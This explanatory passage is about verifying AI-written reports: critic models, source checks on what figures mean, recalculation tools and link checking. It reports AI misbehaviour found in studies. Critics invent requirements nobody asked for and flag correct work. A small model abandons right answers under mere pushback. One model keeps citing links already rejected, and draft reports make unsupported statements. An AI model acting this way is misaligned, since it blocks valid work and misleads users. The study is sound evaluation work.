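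Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons for 4,190 false rejections. In 48%, the model claimed a flaw in the program's logic, often without an example that would show it. In 14% it invented a requirement, in 13% it objected to the handling of boundary cases, and in 12% it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Models invent requirements outside code too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reports that newer models demanded specific wording or extra reasoning that the instructions had not required. A critic of a market report might object that a correct revenue figure lacks a regional breakdown that nobody asked for.

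A critic from another model family can add false alarms. In Song's follow-up, about 9% of the outside models' unmatched findings seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge. In most of these, the model claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist. A critic whose training data end in 2024 could reject a correct 2025 revenue figure because those data contain an older one. A critic's severity ratings are little help in telling which of its objections are correct. The outside models labelled 70% of their correct findings major or critical, but also 55% of the unmatched ones.

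A critic from a different model can raise nearly as many false alarms as a model checking its own work. *ACT as Human* (2025) compared critics of image labels on about 50,000 images. GPT-4o raised 2,805 false alarms when it checked its own labels, and the best critic from another model raised 2,692.

A critic's objections are less likely to be right when the draft has fewer errors. Suppose a critic flags 60% of wrong figures and 10% of correct ones. In a report with 100 figures, 20 of them wrong, it will flag 12 wrong figures and 8 correct ones, so 60% of its objections are right. If only 8 figures are wrong, it will flag about 5 wrong figures and 9 correct ones, so only 34% are right. *CLFEC* reports the same pattern in Chinese professional writing, where models' corrections were less precise in texts with fewer errors, partly because the models changed the style despite instructions not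 to.

### When the writer accepts bad criticism

False alarms don't damage the report if the writer rejects them. In the report with 8 wrong figures, the same critic flags on average 4.8 wrong figures and 9.2 correct ones. If the writer repairs 70% of the wrong figures flagged, it fixes about 3.4. The table shows the result if the writer also makes a correct figure wrong each time it acts on a false alarm.

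| Share of false alarms the writer acts on | Errors repaired | Errors added | Wrong figures afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.4 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 25% | 3.4 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 3.4 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 100% | 3.4 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

The critic makes the report worse if the writer acts on more than about 37% of the false alarms. Some models would exceed that. In Tran's experiment, a small model gave up 60% of its right answers when a user merely said they were wrong. RefineBench's high scores for guided revision are an upper bound, partly because its feedback contained no false alarms.

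Mistaken approval can also do harm when the critic's verdict guides the next revision. Jin and colleagues had their six models answer, check and revise over five rounds, and average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers ended up wrong and approved, and at most 6% ended up right. With MirageCheck as the critic, final accuracy was 41.3%, so better checking prevented the loss but brought almost no gain.

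A writer could ask for evidence before acting on a critic's objection. Jin and Chen propose a filter that does this for code. It runs the original program and the critic's fixed version through the same tests, so that a working program isn't rejected just because the critic's explanation is persuasive. Revenue figures can't be tested this way, but a critic that calls one wrong can quote the line in the accounts that gives a different figure.

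## Checking figures against their sources

The invented company's $5.2bn figure agrees with the rest of the draft, so a model that misinterprets it will not find the error by rereading. The model needs evidence from outside the text, such as the company's accounts, and a critic can quote those only if it has opened them.

Asking a model the same question several times doesn't reliably reveal wrong figures. Some detectors collect several answers, group them by meaning, and treat disagreement as a sign that the model is guessing. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested such detectors on tasks that included summarising synthetic financial texts with similar names and nearby figures. When a model got these summaries wrong, all its answers fell into one group 99% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the standard measure of disagreement ranked a wrong summary as more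 suspect than a right one 49% of the time, no better than chance. A finer measure did so 75% of the time, so repeated answers do carry some information. The standard measure may have missed some disagreement because it groups answers by overall similarity and could treat two that differ only in a figure as the same.

### Why finding the number is not enough

The simplest source check searches the cited page for the number. This catches many unsupported statistics, but it can miss a number that the page gives for something else. Suppose a report claims that a company's 2025 revenue was $5.2bn, and the cited page says that fourth-quarter revenue was $1.3bn, an annualised rate of $5.2bn. The checker finds $5.2bn on the page and wrongly passes the claim.

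*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a figure passes this kind of check but has the wrong meaning. Three AI agents answered 540 questions using 2,163 documents, nearly all of them filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A program checked each number in two ways. In the value check, it compared the digits with the cited passage or, for a calculated figure, verified the arithmetic. In the binding check, it tested whether the number belonged to the company, concept, period, unit and scope that the agent had given it.

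Zhu and colleagues use the term "right number, wrong account" for a figure that passes the value check but fails the binding check. Most of these figures are conflated, but the term also covers correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs.

| Model | Passed value check | Passed binding check | Right number, wrong account | Same error, questions on fund holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 18.2% |
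| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% | 34.3% |

The agents did worst on questions about the combined holdings of an investment group. For example, one question was how many shares in the games company Take-Two the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, the number held by one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645. On these questions, about 91% of the agents' figures passed the value check, but fewer than half passed the binding check. The exact rates are uncertain because the questions covered only nine groups.

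Sometimes the information needed to interpret a number isn't on the page. For example, fund managers reported the value of their holdings in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023, and in dollars since then. A checker that reads the right row but doesn't know about this change can be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

The question can also be ambiguous. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) gives the example of "the revenue of Amazon", which could refer to a month, a quarter or a year. No passage can confirm an answer until someone specifies the period.

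### A check of every field

A sufficient check compares what the number refers to as well as the number itself:

1. List every figure in the report, including those expressed in words.
2. For each one, record the company, measure, period, unit and scope that the report gives it.
3. Find a source passage and record the same fields from it, using column headings, footnotes and definitions as well as the line that contains the number.
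4. Compare the value and every field.
5. Recalculate each derived figure with a program, using only inputs that have passed the comparison.
6. Mark each figure as supported, contradicted or unconfirmed.

The table applies the comparison to the draft's revenue figure.

| Field | Draft | Cited page | Annual accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | **5.2** | **5.2** | 4.2 |
| Company | The company | The company | The company |
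| Measure | Revenue | Annualised revenue | Revenue |
| Period | 2025 | Last quarter of 2025 | 2025 |
| Unit | Billions of dollars | Billions of dollars | Billions of dollars |
| Scope | Whole company | Whole company | Whole company |

The cited page gives the same value as the draft but for a different measure and period, so it doesn't support the claim. It doesn't disprove it either, because a company's annual revenue could happen to equal its annualised fourth-quarter revenue. The annual accounts contradict the claim because they match the draft in every field except the value. If the checker can't obtain them, it should mark the figure as unconfirmed. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) follow the same rule in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*. They count a mismatch in period, scope or measure as an error only if a properly matched passage contradicts the claim.

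The program then uses the $4.2bn to correct growth to 20% and the market share to 16%. If it used the draft's revenue figure, it would confirm both wrong percentages. The $26bn market size probably comes from a different source, so it needs its own check. If nobody can confirm it, the market share also remains unconfirmed, even though the division is correct.

A checker should not take the formula from the draft either, because the draft may have used the wrong one. *VeriFin* (2026), a system for checking answers about company filings, works out the formula independently of the answer. It takes the values from the filings' machine-readable tags and gives no verdict if it can't establish the facts or the formula.

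*PaperAnchor* automates recalculation for research papers. For every number it writes, the agent also writes a short Python function that calculates the number from the raw data. A program runs the function and checks that the result rounds to the printed value. It also checks that the function reads unchanged data files and does not simply contain the answer. These checks use no language model and take under a second for most papers.

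This method doesn't check whether the function calculates what the sentence describes. A function could count 14 data series where the sentence means 12 distinct ones, and the number would still pass. A function that multiplied the company's fourth-quarter revenue by four would also pass, because it would return exactly $5.2bn. A program can check the arithmetic, but comparing the fields with the sentence is a separate step.

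### Critics that use evidence

Much of this work began with three methods from 2022 and 2023. RARR searches for evidence about the claims in a finished draft and edits those that the evidence contradicts. CRITIC lets a model check its output with tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and then revise it. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions about its draft and answers them separately, so the draft's wording has less influence on the answers.

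*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a survey of these and later methods, points out that Chain-of-Verification still relies on the model's own memory. A model that misunderstood the $5.2bn could therefore give the same answer again. The survey also describes a test in which RARR and another editor, EFEC, revised the same drafts using the same evidence. On one set of 150 passages, EFEC increased support from the evidence by 12.9 points and RARR by 8.0, but RARR preserved the draft's intended meaning in 90% of cases and EFEC in only 16%. A revision can therefore be better supported but no longer make the writer's intended point.

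More recent experiments have tested critics on tables and financial text. Yang and colleagues, who counted the table-reading errors described earlier, also used their error detector as a critic. In one test, a model answered each question eight times, and the critic kept the answers with the fewest misread or omitted values. The test included only questions where some of the eight answers had such errors and others did not. On Wikipedia tables, filtering raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 64.6% to 70.4%, and the accuracy of its most common answer from 70.8% to 73.5%. On questions about financial reports, filtering raised the accuracy of the most common answer by only 0.6 points.

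In a second test, the critic checked each part of an answer as the model wrote it, and the model rewrote rejected parts, with up to eight attempts. The critic was either Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was given the correct final answer, or a much smaller model trained for the task, which was not. In practice, a critic would not have the correct answer. The table shows accuracy across all questions.

| Model and questions | No critic | Small critic | Critic shown the answer |
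|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, general tables | 77.5% | 78.5% | 79.3% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B, general tables | 54.8% | 61.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, general tables | 54.6% | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, financial reports | 63.2% | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B, financial reports | 46.9% | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, financial reports | 58.9% | 59.5% | 59.7% |

The largest gain, 12 points, came from the critic that saw the answer. Without the answer, the largest gain was 6.9 points, and gains on financial reports ranged from 0.3 to 3.1 points. On those reports, the small critic also left most table-reading errors in place, and the share of Qwen3-8B's answers with at least one such error fell only from 33.6% to 31.2%.

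The kind of error used in training also mattered. The small critic, trained on errors a model had actually made, detected errors better than an untrained version on every combination of model and question set. A version trained on planted errors did worse than the untrained one on financial reports, which fits the earlier finding that models trained on planted errors often fail to recognise natural ones.

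Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) also used planted errors to build the financial checker in *FRED*. They inserted wrong numbers, periods, companies and other errors into answers about financial reports, then trained small models to mark and correct them. Each model received the relevant passage from the report. The table compares their best model, a trained version of Phi-4, with two OpenAI models. The first three columns give F1, which combines precision and recall.

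| Checker | Any error | Wrong numbers | Wrong periods | Facts supported after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | – | – | – | 40.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 77.8% | 23.5% | 24.6% | 40.1% |
| o3 | 90.3% | 52.2% | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Phi-4, trained | 97.5% | 86.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% |

GPT-4.1 mini scored 77.8% at identifying errors, but about two thirds of the training examples contained an error, and if the test had the same mix, a checker that flagged every answer would score about 81%. The model's edits also brought no improvement. The trained Phi-4 was clearly better at identifying errors, but it had a small lead in editing according to only one of the three judge models, and the other two rated o3 higher. It is unclear whether the model called o3 was really o3, because the researchers describe o3 as another name for GPT-4o, which is a different model.

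The results suggest that a good checker can repair most planted errors when it is given the right passage. To check a real report, it would first have to find that passage, and the errors would be natural ones, unlike those it was trained on.

### Making the writer use the check

Source checks can also find references that do not exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web links that ten models and agents had cited. They counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of the page. The share of invented links ranged from 3.0% to 13.3%, and Google's deep research agent had the highest share. OpenAI's agent had many dead links, but about two thirds of them led to pages that had once existed.

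The researchers then gave three models a tool for checking links while they answered 435 questions written by experts. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The true rates may be higher, because the tool could not classify 10% to 20% of each model's links, and a more detailed breakdown lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented.

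A link-checking tool helps little if the model doesn't use its results. The smaller GPT-5 nano kept producing links that the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. A working link also doesn't confirm the figure it is cited for. The page cited for the company's $5.2bn is real, so its link would pass the check.

In *KAPPA*, the system for checking proofs in statistics papers, agents record their work as they check a paper, and a coordinating agent writes a report from those records. Before delivery, a separate agent compares every statement in the report with the records. This agent found 224 problems in 14 first drafts, with between 9 and 25 in each draft and at least one major problem in 12 of them.

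Most of the problems were minor, such as wrong line numbers. The major ones were statements that the records did not support. For example, one draft advised a paper's authors to add an argument, although the agents' own notes showed that no review had suggested it. These errors resemble unsupported statistics more than conflated figures, since the reports concerned proofs.

The fact-checking agent had three advantages over the coordinator: a stronger model, a fresh context, and the specific task of comparing the report with the records. The evaluation does not separate their effects or measure how many errors the fact-checker missed. It does show that access to the records did not keep the coordinator's own drafts free of errors.

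In *PaperAnchor*, agents revised research papers containing 138 planted errors. When the main writing model could choose whether to use a number checker, as many errors remained as without it. When the checker ran automatically after every edit and showed the model what was wrong, none of the planted errors remained. This also worked for a model told to keep its results favourable. When language models reviewed papers with five wrong numbers, more than 90% of the reviews quoted at least one of those numbers, but the scores fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. A process that revises papers only when they score low would therefore leave many such errors uncorrected.

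### How far a source check gets

Luo and colleagues applied a field-by-field check to complete reports. Four AI agents wrote 1,440 investment memos about 30 companies, using official documents that the researchers supplied. An automated checker compared 77,272 claims with the same documents. The table shows the results for an average memo, calculated from the totals.

| Result | Claims per memo |
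|---|---|
| Supported | 23.5 |
| Partly supported | 18.8 |
| Not suitable for a factual check | 6.7 |
| Unconfirmed | 4.0 |
| Contradicted | 0.7 |

Only 1.2% to 1.8% of each agent's claims contradicted the documents, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one such claim. If the errors had been spread at random, about 52% of memos would have had at least one, so the errors tended to cluster in the same memos.

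Some errors were claims that a company had not disclosed a figure when the documents contained it. The agent running on GPT-5.5 made 132 of these claims. One memo gave Home Depot's comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the earnings release reported growth of 0.8%. A check should therefore also cover claims that a figure is missing.

Human reviewers agreed with the checker on 188 of the 200 contradictions they examined. The researchers also audited claims that the checker had marked as supported, but the paper leaves the results blank, so the number of wrong figures the checker missed is unknown.

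NumTrace gives a rough idea of how many errors a careful check can miss. A financial analyst reviewed a sample of its checking program's decisions on whether figures had the right meaning. About 20% of the figures the program rejected were correct, and about 5% of those it accepted were wrong. At these rates, the program caught only about 60% of the figures with the wrong meaning, even though it had reference answers, which would not exist for a new report. An earlier version wrongly rejected many more correct figures. Fixing its faults raised Claude's pass rate from 70.8% to 93.8% with no change to Claude's answers.

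### What is left for a human reader

The checker may misread a source the same way the writer did, especially since different models tend to make similar mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that even Claude Sonnet 3.7 could be swayed by an answer it was checking, so they showed it the correct answer. Recording the fields from the source before looking at the draft may help. Tagged data could also help, because it avoids most errors of scale. Neither precaution would help if the checker chose the wrong line in the accounts.

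Sources can also disagree because they define a measure differently. Zhu and colleagues used 216 rules to produce their reference answers. They chose 194 of these themselves, and another reasonable choice could give a different value. For example, Claude reported ExxonMobil's long-term debt due within a year when the question asked for all its current debt. The two amounts, 4,892 and 4,955, are close enough to confuse, and each is correct for what it measures. In the invented report, two research firms might give different market sizes because only one includes services. The checker should show both figures with their definitions rather than choose the one that agrees with the draft.

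Counting how many sources give each figure won't necessarily settle a disagreement because, as Huang notes, several retrieved pages may be based on one article. A person may have to find the original source and decide which definition suits the report.

Some sources won't open. When Rao and colleagues used a real browser to check 600 links that their tool couldn't classify, 89% were live or blocked automated access, so a failed link is weak evidence that a source is invented. A figure whose source won't open should be treated as unconfirmed until someone with access has read the page. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written financial reports, also has separate counts for claims that a checker can't verify and claims that are missing from their cited sources.

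Recalculating a figure is quick, but finding and interpreting the right passage takes time. If a person needed three minutes per claim, an average memo from Luo's experiment would take about two hours and 40 minutes to check in full. Checking only the claims marked partly supported, unconfirmed or contradicted would take about 70 minutes, but would miss any wrong figures marked as supported. A reader with less time could start with the figures used to calculate others, such as the 2025 revenue in the invented report.
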